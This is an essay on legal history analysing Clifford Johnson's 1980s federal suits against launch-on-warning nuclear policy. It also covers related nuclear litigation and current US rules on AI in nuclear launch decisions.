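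She did have a plan, which had two stages. Johnson would first use public statements to prove that officials threatened to launch on warning, and would ask for a declaration that doing so in peacetime was unconstitutional. He would not call military witnesses or try to find out what orders they were under. If he won, members of the armed forces who took the declaration seriously might be ready to testify, and he could use their evidence to seek an injunction. (The transcript has "unconscientious" where Brisson presumably said something closer to the opposite.)

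The first stage of the suit avoided a serious obstacle, the government's power to withhold military secrets from a court. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who died in it. A plaintiff who had to prove what was in the nuclear war plan would probably have been refused the evidence too.

The plan also made the suit look hypothetical. Brisson said Johnson wanted the court to declare that launching on warning would be unconstitutional "if this is ordered". That is close to asking for legal advice, which federal judges do not give. In 1793 the Supreme Court justices declined to answer questions from President Washington's administration about American neutrality in the war between Britain and France. A manufacturer who asks for a declaration that his product does not infringe a patent can at least show the judge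 the product, whereas Johnson was proposing not to look at the launch procedures at all.

It would also have been difficult to tell whether officials had obeyed. The President could have stopped threatening to launch on warning without changing the missile crews' orders. In that case, winning the declaration would not have made an accident less likely unless the witnesses Brisson hoped for came forward.

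### The Vietnam cases

When the court asked Brisson about *Baker*, she cited three of the suits over the Vietnam War, the closest precedents for a claim that a President was usurping Congress's power to declare war. She used them to show that the Constitution did not leave such disputes to the other branches alone. She said the courts in two of them, *Mottola v. Nixon* and *Atlee v. Laird*, had found the dispute justiciable and sent it back for findings on the merits.

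Brisson was wrong about *Mottola v. Nixon*, which the Ninth Circuit, the court she was addressing, had decided in 1972. Several military reservists had sued in 1970, after President Nixon announced that American troops were entering Cambodia. Like Johnson, they wanted a declaration and relied on both the Constitution and the United Nations Charter. The trial judge refused to dismiss their case, although he acknowledged that this was "contrary to the weight of decision on these issues". Brisson may have been thinking of his ruling. The appeal judges reversed it and ordered him to dismiss the suit because the reservists lacked standing. They said they therefore did not need to decide whether the dispute was justiciable.

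*Mottola* was a dangerous case for Johnson because its reasoning could be used against him. The reservists argued that the invasion made it more likely that the Army or Air Force would call them up and send them to fight. The judges replied that this might never happen, and that someone who had received an order to go to war should be the one to challenge it. They added that the reservists had an even weaker case as ordinary citizens. Johnson was a civilian, and the accident he feared might never happen and threatened everyone around him equally.

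Brisson could have answered that someone who fears an accidental nuclear war, unlike a reservist, has no second chance to sue. A reservist who loses can sue again if his orders come, and the court will then hear him, but a nuclear war would make the lawsuit useless just as it made the injury certain. She named standing as one of the two issues in the appeal but said little about it, apart from describing the danger as a threat "not only to the plaintiff but to all of us". That was true, but it invited the objection that Johnson's complaint was no different from anybody else's. The judges did not ask her about it.

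*Atlee* did not help her much either. It was another challenge to the Vietnam War, and in 1972 three federal judges in Pennsylvania dismissed it as a political question. The Supreme Court affirmed their decision the following year without giving reasons.

The third case, *Massachusetts v. Laird*, deserved more attention than it got. In 1970 the Massachusetts legislature ordered the state's attorney general to challenge the Vietnam War on behalf of its citizens. The Supreme Court refused to take the case directly. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought respect for the Constitution mattered far more than respect for another branch of government. The state then sued in a lower court and lost. Judge Frank Coffin, a former congressman, wrote the First Circuit's 1971 decision on appeal, and *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints most of it.

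Coffin accepted that plaintiffs serving in Southeast Asia had standing. He listed several practical reasons for staying out of the dispute, such as the difficulty of finding workable standards, but declined to rely on them, partly because people might think the court was avoiding its duty. He relied on the first sign in *Baker* and asked to whom the Constitution had committed the matter. He found that, apart from repelling attacks, it gave the conduct of undeclared hostilities to Congress and the President together. As long as the two agreed, he reasoned, judges could not test one of the President's acts in isolation against a single clause. Because Congress had steadily supported the war in Vietnam, Coffin concluded that "the Constitution has not been breached".

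Lawyers could read this ruling either as a refusal to decide or as a decision for the government. The judges in *Mottola* put it on a list of seven rulings that had treated the war as a political question. Gillman and colleagues leave their readers to work out whether the judges thought so. Coffin admitted that in deciding whether the court could hear the issue, he had also addressed who was right.

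This supports Brisson's best point that morning. She told the court that even the judges who declined to rule on the war had first looked at what Congress had approved, and so had "really" given the plaintiffs a hearing on the merits. Johnson had not had such a hearing. If the answer depended on whether Congress and the President were acting together, a court needed to know what Congress had done about launch on warning, but the case was dismissed before anyone could present evidence on it.

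In other ways *Massachusetts v. Laird* favoured the government. Coffin wrote that a President could repel an attack without Congress, even if this led to a major war. He also suggested that a court might take a different view if Congress opposed a war and "present[ed] the issue in clear terms". Brisson said there was no explicit approval for launch on warning, but Congress had not clearly opposed it either, so the plaintiff was trying to defend the powers of a Congress that had been silent.

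Coffin's reasoning fits a long war much better than a missile launch. He was ruling on "prolonged but undeclared hostilities", in which Congress could oppose the President by refusing money, passing new laws or overriding a veto. Congress would have no time to use any of these powers after a mistaken nuclear launch.

### The government's case

Penrose began by declining to defend the policy. He said the issue was whether judges should be considering launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens.

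The court objected that only Congress could declare war, and told Penrose, "That's not a political question. That's a constitutional issue." Penrose replied that the case did not concern a declaration of war. He said Johnson accepted that the President could launch missiles without a declaration in some circumstances, and objected only to launching before the incoming missiles had landed or to leaving the decision to electronic sensors. Penrose argued that those were military and diplomatic matters, which the Constitution gave to Congress and the President.

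This was clever, and Brisson had made it easier by conceding that her client would have no objection once a war had started. But a person can accept that the President may fire back in a war and still deny that he may begin one. Johnson's argument about Congress rested entirely on the timing, which Penrose treated as a military detail, because the timing determined whether the President was fighting a war already under way or starting one.

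Penrose also said a President could fight wars limited in time and scope, and cited the War Powers Resolution as an example of a procedure for doing so. The court asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be a limited military action.

"It would be limited, I think Your Honor, in time, yes," he said.

"It would be very limited in time for everyone," the court replied.

The War Powers Resolution was a poor choice. It requires a President who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and to withdraw them after sixty days, or ninety at most, unless Congress approves. Congress also specified that the resolution gave the President no new authority, so it could not be the source of a power to launch missiles. Nor would a sixty-day deadline restrain a nuclear war that could end within hours.

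The court also rejected Penrose's claim that Congress had approved the capability by funding it, saying there were "20 million cases on the books" to the contrary. In reply, he could have cited *Massachusetts v. Laird*, where Coffin treated control of military spending as one way for Congress to agree with a President or resist him. But Penrose discussed only *Baker*.

### What Penrose conceded

The court then tried to find out how far the government's position went. It asked whether Article III of the Constitution, which sets out the power of the federal courts, allowed judges to decide if a President had unconstitutionally taken the country to war. Penrose said it did, and agreed that this followed from *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court established that judges could hold the acts of other branches unconstitutional.

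If so, the court said, the government must be asking for "some prudential limitation on that power". A limit is prudential when judges have the authority to decide an issue but think it wiser not to. "Certainly, Your Honor," Penrose answered. He could not say that courts would never have jurisdiction if, for example, a President continued a protracted war beyond the limits of the War Powers Resolution while Congress resisted him and refused to declare war.

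This was a real concession, because judges must leave an issue to another branch if the Constitution commits it entirely to that branch, but if the limit is only prudential, they can decide that a particular case is important enough to hear. Penrose was relying mainly on the first sign in *Baker*, constitutional commitment, while accepting a description of his case that left the judges free to reject it. He could hold both positions only by insisting that Johnson's suit had nothing to do with declaring war, which the court plainly doubted.

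The concession was of limited use to Johnson because Penrose, like Coffin, imagined a court stepping in when Congress and the President were openly fighting over a war that had gone on for some time. On that approach, no court would ever review a launch on warning. Before a launch, the government could say that nothing had happened yet, and afterwards there might be no courts left to hear the case. The judges did not ask Penrose when, if ever, someone could bring the question to them.

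### Bombers over Pearl Harbor and a submarine off Washington

Late in the hearing, the court asked about foreign bombers flying over American soil "in 1940 or thereabouts". One of the bracketed corrections adds Pearl Harbor here. Penrose agreed that the President could respond without first convening Congress.

The example was more favorable to the government than the real case would be. The court had assumed that somebody had already identified the aircraft as bombers and that they were directly overhead. Johnson's complaint was about an earlier step, when a sensor reports an attack and nobody can confirm it by sight. The actual events of December 1941 were less clear-cut than the court's example. Army radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft most of an hour before the attack, but the officer they telephoned told them not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers.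 His mistake counts against the view that human judgment is always the safer part of a warning system, although a mistaken decision to wait did not start a war by itself.

The court saw the difference between the two situations. It said missiles could now arrive within minutes, which left no opportunity for human judgment, and that the United States might respond to an attack that wasn't happening. "In short, we'll start the war rather than defend ourselves," it said. "That's the fear of everybody." It called human or mechanical imperfection the one part of the lawsuit it was inclined to accept at face value. Which kind it had in mind depends on whether one accepts a bracketed correction in the transcript, which contains the words "Machines can make mistakes". Without the correction, the court said only that "we are not perfect".

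Whatever the exact words were, the court did not draw the conclusion Johnson wanted. It went on to ask whether the Constitution prevented the executive from studying the problem and, with money from Congress, building the technology to deal with it. Penrose said Johnson's theory inescapably meant that it did. He said a submarine near Washington could land a missile on the city in three minutes that year, and perhaps in ninety seconds the next. Under Johnson's theory, Congress and the President could not work together on a capability that might make an enemy believe the United States would still respond to a "decapitation" attack, one intended to kill its leaders before they could order retaliation.

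The court thought that being able to respond would be "a powerful deterrent". It also said that the subject might be beyond its capability, "which really raises the political question issue". This was probably the most useful moment of the hearing for the government. The court had found the strategic benefits of a weapons system persuasive, then doubted that it was equipped to judge them. That gave Penrose a strong illustration of the third sign in *Baker*, that a court should not decide a case that first requires a policy choice.

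The court did not pursue a weakness in Penrose's example. No President could give an order within ninety seconds, so a missile force that launched that quickly would have to do so without him, as Johnson alleged and officials denied. If a person had to give the order, the capability would not work against the attack Penrose used to justify it. He could reply that it might still deter an enemy who was unsure, and he later mentioned the American refusal to rule out striking first, which he said people defended partly because it kept adversaries guessing. But that argument concerns whether the policy is wise and does not explain why the Constitution allows it.

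Near the end, the court remarked that "every machine we use, including automobiles" was fallible. Johnson had invited this reply by basing his sixth paragraph on the probability of an error. The remark did not answer Brisson's charge that the President was delegating his decision to a computer.

Penrose was turning to the second sign in *Baker* when the court told him his time was up. He managed only one sentence, arguing that judges had no manageable standard for resolving the case. The same argument had persuaded the trial judge in the Greenham Common suit, and it might have been hard for Brisson to answer, because Johnson had not specified in his complaint how many minutes a President needs for his judgment to count as competent.

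### After the hearing

The judges did not announce a decision that morning. A reversal would have sent the case back to the district court, where Weinberger would have had to answer the complaint or find another ground for ending the suit. But an appeal court may uphold a dismissal on a different ground from the trial judge's, and after *Mottola*, standing was an obvious one.

Neither the transcript of the hearing at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit nor the published opinion in Johnson's later suit records how Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins ruled on his first suit. The later opinion, *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), has the same name and defendant but concerns a new complaint, with different lawyers for Johnson and three different judges. The first panel most likely left the dismissal in place, since Johnson would have had little reason to start again if it had revived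 his suit. He could sue again because a dismissal under the political question doctrine or for lack of standing does not settle whether the plaintiff's claim is right, although the government could object that he was reopening the same question about the court's power.

Johnson also changed the wording of his complaint. The first one challenged the capability to launch on warning, and the court had spent much of Brisson's time asking whether that capability existed. The second challenged launch on warning itself and alleged that the government was implementing it.

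## How did the Ninth Circuit rule in 1988, and why did some other nuclear suits get further?

Three Ninth Circuit judges ended Johnson's second suit by holding that he lacked standing. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* dates the ruling 27 June 1988. The district court had dismissed the suit as a political question, as it had his first complaint in 1984, but the appeal judges did not decide whether that was correct.

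Other suits about nuclear weapons were getting further. In March the same court had allowed opponents of a military radio network to sue over its towers, and in May another appeals court had revived a suit over the MX missile. Those plaintiffs wanted the Air Force to study the environmental effects of its plans properly, while Johnson wanted a ruling on who may start a war.

### The second complaint

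Johnson had rewritten his definition. Under the 1984 version, one could argue that agreement between a satellite and a radar was enough confirmation. The new version, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in a footnote, covered a launch in response to a "valid tactical (in-flight) warning" of Soviet missiles, before "unequivocal confirmation of a detonation" that directly injured the United States or its allies. Only an explosion would now count as confirmation, regardless of how many sensors agreed.

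This definition was much clearer, and close to the Joint Chiefs' own phrase, "prior to first impact", but it was harder to defend. "Valid" suggests a warning that officers had checked and accepted, so the definition plainly covered a launch in response to real missiles that every sensor had tracked, which is when a President's right to repel an attack is strongest. Oddly, it also excluded an American launch made a minute after a single Soviet warhead exploded in West Germany, even if the ICBMs reported to be heading for Montana were only a computer error.

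Johnson kept his two claims about the powers of Congress and the President and added one under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life or property without due process of law, or to take private property without just compensation. He alleged that launch on warning threatened his life and property without compensating him. The new claim was useful because the right to due process belonged to Johnson himself. The other two concerned the powers of Congress and the President, who had not complained about losing them.

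Johnson also mentioned the United Nations Charter and the National Environmental Policy Act, but only in a footnote. The appeal judges refused to consider either because he had not argued them in his brief.

The district court dismissed the new complaint on 29 April 1987 and later refused to alter its judgment. (The published opinion dates that refusal to June 1986, which is ten months before the judgment and presumably a misprint for 1987.) The appeal opinion does not identify which of the six signs in *Baker v. Carr* the district judge found.

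### Judge Beezer's opinion

Judge Robert Beezer wrote the short appeal opinion for himself and Judges Pregerson and Boochever. He began with the test for standing, which requires an actual injury that "fairly can be traced" to the defendant and a "substantial likelihood" that the court's ruling would remedy it.

Beezer added a rule from *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976) that a plaintiff cannot fill a gap in this chain with speculation. In *Simon*, poor patients had sued the Treasury for giving tax benefits to hospitals that turned them away. The patients had suffered, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could only guess that the Treasury was the reason, because the hospitals might still have turned them away under a stricter tax rule.

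Beezer applied this reasoning to Johnson in one sentence, writing that inferences about the "uncertain and indefinite effects" of strategic defence policy were speculative at best. He did not say whether he doubted that launch on warning would lead to an accidental launch, or that Soviet retaliation for an accidental launch would kill Johnson in California. He probably meant the first, since the second was hardly doubtful.

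Beezer next called Johnson's knowledge of computers irrelevant to standing. The law requires a personal stake, and the Supreme Court had held in 1972 that even a long-standing and well-informed interest in a problem is not one. An engineer cannot sue over a dangerous bridge just because he has studied it, but a commuter who has to drive across it might be able to. This reasoning is sound, but Johnson's expertise could still have mattered as evidence of how likely the computers were to fail. Beezer did not discuss that or the record of false alerts.

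Johnson had relied on two precedents. The more important was *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), in which people living near two planned nuclear power stations challenged a law that capped the damages anyone could recover after an accident. They too argued that the government was putting their lives and property at risk without ensuring adequate compensation. The Supreme Court allowed them to sue, but Beezer pointed out that it had relied on the immediate harm to their surroundings, not the hypothetical harm of an accident.

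The other precedent, *Forelaws on Board v. Johnson*, was an environmental suit against a different Johnson over contracts for electric power in the Pacific Northwest. The plaintiff in that case lived in the affected region and bought electricity there. Beezer found that Clifford Johnson had no similar connection to launch on warning, since a resident of Ohio would have been in the same danger.

He concluded that Johnson had alleged only a hypothetical injury and a "generalized grievance", the kind of complaint people should take to their elected representatives. He therefore did not need to consider the political question doctrine.

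The ruling therefore did not settle whether launch on warning existed or was constitutional. Beezer also quoted the requirement that a ruling be likely to help the plaintiff, but did not discuss whether a declaration would have made Johnson safer.

If Johnson merely lacked standing, someone else might still be able to sue, but no one could if the issue were a political question, which belongs entirely to Congress and the President. One possible plaintiff was Major Harold Hering, who in 1973, while training for a missile launch crew, asked how he could know that an order to fire had come from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Losing a career is a clear personal injury, although an officer in that position would also face the military's wide power over its own personnel.

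### Was the danger too speculative?

Judges had good reason to be cautious about Johnson's claimed injury. Launch on warning might cause an accidental war, but its supporters said it made a deliberate Soviet attack less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that it adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of accidental war and cuts the yearly chance of a Soviet attack from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The total risk falls from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and Johnson is safer. If the chance of an attack falls only to 2.5 in 1,000, the total rises to 3.5 in 1,000 and he is in more danger.

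Before agreeing to hear the case, a judge would have had to resolve the main strategic argument about launch on warning to determine whether Johnson was worse off overall. And if a small change in the risk of war were enough for standing, anyone could sue over a new bomber, a naval exercise or an arms treaty, and the courts would end up reviewing most of defence policy.

Johnson had a partial answer, because judges do not normally subtract a plaintiff's benefits from his losses when they consider standing. If a power station warms a man's lake, he can sue even if the station also gives him cheap electricity. By the same reasoning, the added risk of an accident would count by itself, even if launch on warning also strengthened deterrence.

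*Duke Power* did not settle whether a risk of catastrophe can be an injury before the catastrophe happens. The Supreme Court said it need not determine whether the possibility of a nuclear accident, or people's present fear of one, was concrete enough. It could leave that question open because the power stations would also warm two lakes and release small amounts of radiation. Beezer was right that the Court had relied on those harms, so the case helped Johnson less than he wanted, but it doesn't establish that a risk of disaster is never enough.

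In *Duke Power*, the plaintiffs got into court by citing harm from the power stations' warm water, then argued about compensation for a nuclear accident. The Supreme Court said the harm and the argument did not have to match, as long as the law they were challenging had caused the harm. The trial judge had found that the companies would not have built the stations without that law's cap on damages. Johnson would likewise have needed an ordinary harm caused by launch on warning. Living beside a warning radar would not have been enough, because the Air Force also needed its radars to warn the bombers and would have kept them whatever a court declared about missiles.

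Beezer's other objection was that everybody shared the danger. The best reply is in *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), on which the *Forelaws* opinion he quoted had relied. A group of law students had sued over a surcharge on railway freight, arguing that it would discourage recycling and so leave more litter in the parks they used around Washington. The Supreme Court let them sue, although the chain of events was long and the harm widespread. It reasoned that otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". The same reasoning applies to an accidental nuclear war, which would do about as much harm, to as many people, as any government action could.

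By the 1980s the Supreme Court had become much stricter about standing than it was in *SCRAP*, and Beezer followed its newer cases. The result was also consistent with his own court's 1972 ruling against the Vietnam-era reservists, whose injury the judges called "contingent and speculative" in an opinion published on Justia. Given those precedents, few panels would have ruled for Johnson. Beezer's opinion is less persuasive on why Johnson's fear was speculative, because he didn't discuss how often the warning system had failed or how long anyone would have had to notice a failure.

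### *Baker v. Carr* and launch on warning

If the judges had found that Johnson had standing, they would have had to decide whether the district court was right about the political question doctrine. The answer depends on which of his claims is considered.

The first sign in *Baker* is that the Constitution commits the issue to Congress or the President. The government's best precedent was probably *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). After National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio, other students asked federal judges to supervise the Guard's training and weapons. The Supreme Court refused. It said that decisions about how to train, equip and control a military force are professional judgments under the authority of the elected branches. A judge who reviewed missile crews' checklists would be doing a similar job.

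Johnson's claim about Congress was different because it concerned which elected branch had to agree before the country went to war. The Constitution divides military power between Congress and the President, but it does not clearly make either of them the final judge of where the division lies. *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), one of the cases the Second Circuit cited against the Greenham women, supports Johnson here, because judges have to decide what a clause means before they can say what it leaves to another branch. The House of Representatives had refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell, and argued that the Constitution left the qualifications of members to the House alone. The Supreme Court interpreted the clause, found that it covered only the qualifications listed in the Constitution, and ruled for Powell.

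A federal judge in San Francisco had made the same distinction in 1970, in the Cambodia suit that the Ninth Circuit later ordered him to dismiss. He thought no court could judge the wisdom of the Vietnam War, but he called it a "narrow, legal question" whether the branch with the constitutional power to wage the war had authorised it. The Ninth Circuit ordered the dismissal on standing grounds, so it did not address this reasoning.

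The second sign, the lack of a workable standard, was worse for Johnson's claim about the President, because the Constitution provides no way to determine how many minutes competent judgment takes. With the new definition, a judge can identify the launches Johnson objected to, because anyone can tell whether a warhead has exploded. But Johnson still had to show that the constitutional line falls at an explosion, and the framers' debates about sudden attacks suggest that it doesn't.

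The third sign concerns policy choices that do not belong to judges. A declaration against launch on warning would in practice have required the United States to ride out an attack with its ICBMs still in their silos. That is a choice between military strategies, and the judges at the 1985 hearing had been uneasy about making it. But courts sometimes block a policy without choosing a better one. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorised it, and did not need to decide how much steel the Army required.

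The other three signs all concern the trouble a court can cause by contradicting another branch, and they were stronger here than usual. A ruling that no President could lawfully launch on a warning would reduce the uncertainty that Reagan wanted Soviet planners to feel. That harm is serious, but it would arise in a lawsuit over any deliberately ambiguous policy, including one that was plainly unconstitutional.

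The district court should probably have treated the claims separately. The claim about competent judgment gave a judge little to apply except his own opinion of military procedures. But whether a President needs Congress's authority before adopting a standing plan to launch on warning is a legal question, even if he probably doesn't need it when the attack is real. The Supreme Court had divided a case this way in *Luther v. Borden*.

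Some judges worried that their colleagues found the doctrine too convenient. *Anticipating Lamm v. Weinberger II (Romer v. Carlucci)*, a Creighton University law review article about the MX suit, opens with a 1984 warning from an appeals court in Washington that the doctrine was a "tempting refuge from the adjudication of difficult constitutional claims". The plaintiff in that case, an American, said the US military had taken over his cattle ranch in Honduras to train Salvadoran soldiers, and the court let him sue. His case was much easier than Johnson's because he alleged a specific harm to his own property.

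The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in 2012, in a dispute over whether Congress could let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" printed in their passports. The lower courts had refused to hear the case, and the Supreme Court told them to decide it. Ramsey (2018) describes that decision as an apparent "major shift" in how courts approach disputes over the separation of powers. It came 24 years after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, too late for Johnson, and would not have helped him establish standing.

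The Ninth Circuit soon heard another case involving a military computer system. On 3 July 1988, six days after Beezer's ruling, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's computers had correctly recorded it as climbing, but some sailors reported that it was descending towards them. Relatives of the dead sued the United States and several defence contractors, including General Electric, RCA and Computer Sciences Corporation.

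In *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the political question doctrine did not bar the relatives' suit. They wanted money for a past loss, so a court could hear the case without telling the Navy how to operate. They still lost, because the government cannot be sued without its consent and Congress had not consented to suits over combat in time of war. The court took "time of war" to include the undeclared fighting in the Gulf. The suit against the contractors also failed.

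### Four suits with different results

Most of the nuclear suits of the 1980s that avoided Johnson's difficulties used the National Environmental Policy Act, which he had mentioned only in a footnote. Under that act, a federal agency whose plans would significantly affect the environment must first prepare an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency may then go ahead even if the effects are bad. A judge enforcing the act therefore rules on whether the agency has studied the matter adequately, not on the agency's decision to proceed.

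| Suit | Claim | Remedy sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greenham Women v. Reagan* (1985) | Deploying cruise missiles in Britain violated the Constitution and international law | An order stopping the deployment | Dismissed as a political question, and as unripe for two members of Congress |
| *No GWEN Alliance v. Aldridge* (1988) | The Air Force had not studied the effects of nuclear war before building radio towers | An impact statement | The judges heard the case and ruled for the Air Force |
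| *Lamm v. Weinberger*, later *Romer v. Carlucci* (1987 and 1988) | The impact statement for the MX missile was inadequate | A better statement | The judges reversed a political question dismissal but limited what the Air Force had to study |
| *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) | The Navy had not assessed the danger of storing nuclear weapons on Oahu | An impact statement | The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy because the facts were secret |

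The Greenham plaintiffs asked for the most. Thirteen women and their children, with Representatives Ron Dellums and Ted Weiss, brought the suit that reached the Second Circuit. The trial judge dismissed it in July 1984, the same month Johnson first lost. The women's argument depended partly on whether the missiles made nuclear war more likely, and to decide that, a judge would have had to choose between rival theories of deterrence. Well over a hundred organisations filed briefs supporting them, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and many local councils and peace groups.

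The councils ranged from Hackney in London to Cumnock and Doon Valley in Scotland. Such broad support does not strengthen a plaintiff's legal position, and if anything it suggests that elections and parliaments should settle the dispute.

In dealing with the two members of Congress, the judges relied on a 1979 opinion by Justice Lewis Powell. It came in a case where Barry Goldwater, later co-author of the report on false alerts, sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent. Powell thought the courts should stay out until Congress as a whole had confronted the President. On that view, individual members could not have saved Johnson's claim about the power to declare war, because Congress had never voted against launch on warning.

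In an older suit, *Pauling v. McNamara* (D.C. Circuit, 1964), the chemist Linus Pauling and others had asked for even more. They wanted the court to stop the United States from exploding nuclear weapons that produced radiation. As an alternative, they proposed an order that would take effect only if the Supreme Court of the Soviet Union issued a matching one. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing and the matter was unsuitable for a court to decide. He also found that the law authorised the tests and that the plaintiffs had already lost an earlier case on the subject.

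*No GWEN Alliance* is the closest comparison with *Johnson* because the same court decided both cases within four months. GWEN, the Ground Wave Emergency Network, was a chain of radio towers designed to carry military messages despite interference from nuclear explosions. It was apparently the launch-order network that Johnson criticised in his 1989 letter to the RISKS Forum. The Air Force had written a series of short environmental assessments and concluded that it did not need a full impact statement. Opponents in Lane County, Oregon, wanted a full statement that covered the effects of nuclear war.

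According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the judges found that the group had standing because it had specifically alleged harm to members who lived in or used the areas around the towers. They then held that the Air Force did not have to study nuclear war, the plaintiffs' main concern, because the connection between building a radio tower and fighting such a war was too remote. Beezer later cited *No GWEN* against Johnson for the rule that a plaintiff needs a personal stake.

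The MX suit went further. Richard Lamm, the Governor of Colorado, and several environmental groups objected to the Air Force's impact statement on putting MX missiles in old Minuteman silos. (The case changed its name when Roy Romer succeeded Lamm and Frank Carlucci succeeded Weinberger.) The district court dismissed the suit as a political question. In 1987 three judges of the Eighth Circuit disagreed, because a court could check the statement without reviewing the decision to deploy the missiles. One judge dissented in part. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (1987), he objected because he thought the majority was requiring the Air Force to evaluate an intentional launch of some of the missiles.

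The full court then reheard the case. In the May 1988 opinion, Judge Gerald Heaney again reversed the political question dismissal, but he used a section of a defence spending law to limit the review (Justia, 1988). The Air Force did not have to consider other weapons or other ways of basing the MX, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Romer v. Carlucci* (1988). Colorado could therefore argue about the quality of the study but not about whether the country needed the missile.

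These plaintiffs had three advantages over Johnson. They lived near something the military was building, Congress had given judges a standard to apply, and the remedy was a document. Johnson would probably still have lost if he had argued his environmental claim properly. In 1983 the Supreme Court had held that the act did not cover people's fear of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of a serious accident in 1979, because a risk is not itself an effect on the physical environment. *No GWEN Alliance* also weighed against such a claim, and Johnson's would have been weaker still because launch on warning did not require a new tower.

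### When the facts are secret

*Catholic Action of Hawaii* would also have been an obstacle for Johnson. The Navy had built bunkers on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons, but it would neither confirm nor deny that it kept any there. The Ninth Circuit's compromise, as a lawyer explained when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, was to order the Navy to prepare a "hypothetical" impact statement on what might happen if nuclear weapons were at the site. The public would have learned about the danger without learning whether the weapons were there.

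The Supreme Court rejected this in 1981. It held that the Navy had to prepare a statement only if it proposed to store nuclear weapons in the bunkers, and that building bunkers that could hold them was not such a proposal. If the Navy did propose it, officials had to consider the environmental effects but could keep the study secret. Because the proposal itself would also be secret, no court could determine whether the Navy had obeyed the law, so nobody outside the government could enforce it.

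Lower courts applied the decision strictly. In 1982 a federal judge in California dismissed a similar challenge to another naval weapons depot, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982) records. He held that even weapons known to be able to carry nuclear warheads did not prove a plan to store nuclear weapons.

An environmental group in New York, Hudson River Sloop Clearwater, then tried to get around the secrecy by using public statements. It sued over the Navy's plan to base a battleship and its escorts in New York Harbor. According to McCaull, who criticised the Navy's policy in a California law journal, the group's complaint cited testimony to a House committee by Rear Admiral Stephen Hostettler, who directed the cruise missile programme. He had said that every version of the Tomahawk missile would go on ships of that class. One version was nuclear. The group still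 lost. McCaull called the Navy's refusal to discuss the risk illogical and dangerous, but accepted that the Supreme Court's precedent supported it.

At the 1985 hearing, Claudia Brisson had also proposed to prove Johnson's case from officials' public statements, but their statements about launch on warning were much vaguer than Hostettler's testimony about the Tomahawk. Unlike the New York group, she could argue that the threat to launch on warning was itself unconstitutional. If so, the public statements were the conduct Johnson objected to, and he needed no secret documents to prove them. But that argument had led the judges to ask whether he was complaining about anything real. The second complaint answered their question, but with an allegation that he could prove only from the war plan.

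Secrecy also made Johnson's injury look more speculative than it might have been, because he could not cite the Pentagon's own 1981 findings about submarine attacks.

Judges can examine secret documents in private, but they are often reluctant to. In the 1953 case about the bomber crash, the Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force without reading the accident report. The daughter of one of the dead men obtained a declassified copy in 2000. It contained no detailed description of the secret equipment on board, but it showed that the Air Force had not made modifications required to keep the engines from overheating.

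## Could a similar challenge to automated nuclear decisions succeed today?

If Clifford Johnson refiled his second complaint in late 2026, he would probably lose for lack of standing, as he did in 1988. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the political question doctrine, which would help him, but it has also become stricter about suits over future harm. His best hope would be a new statute, because Congress has begun to legislate on AI in nuclear systems.

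### What US law and policy require in late 2026

No act of Congress explicitly bans the military from letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The table lists the rules and commitments that come closest, along with one that favours keeping missiles ready to fire.

| Measure | What it provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Enacted, but only as a statement of policy |
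| Defence act for 2026, section 1061 | The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons | Enacted and binding |
| Limit on ICBM reductions | The Pentagon may not lower the missiles' alert level or deploy fewer than 400 | Enacted and binding |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it |
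| Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" for actions critical to the President's nuclear decisions | Policy of the Biden administration |
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 | The Pentagon may not use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Bill |

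Section 1638, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws, is headed "Statement of policy". Congress uses such statements to tell officials what it wants without ordering them to do anything. In 1981 the Supreme Court read a federal "bill of rights" for people with developmental disabilities as such a statement and held that it gave nobody a right to sue.

Section 1638 is also narrower than it looks. Congress endorsed the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. That covers steps taken after the President decides, such as a crew turning its launch keys, but not how he came to believe that an attack was under way. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode welcomed the section for keeping final authorization under human control, but read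 it as allowing AI in early warning, where Johnson saw most of the danger.

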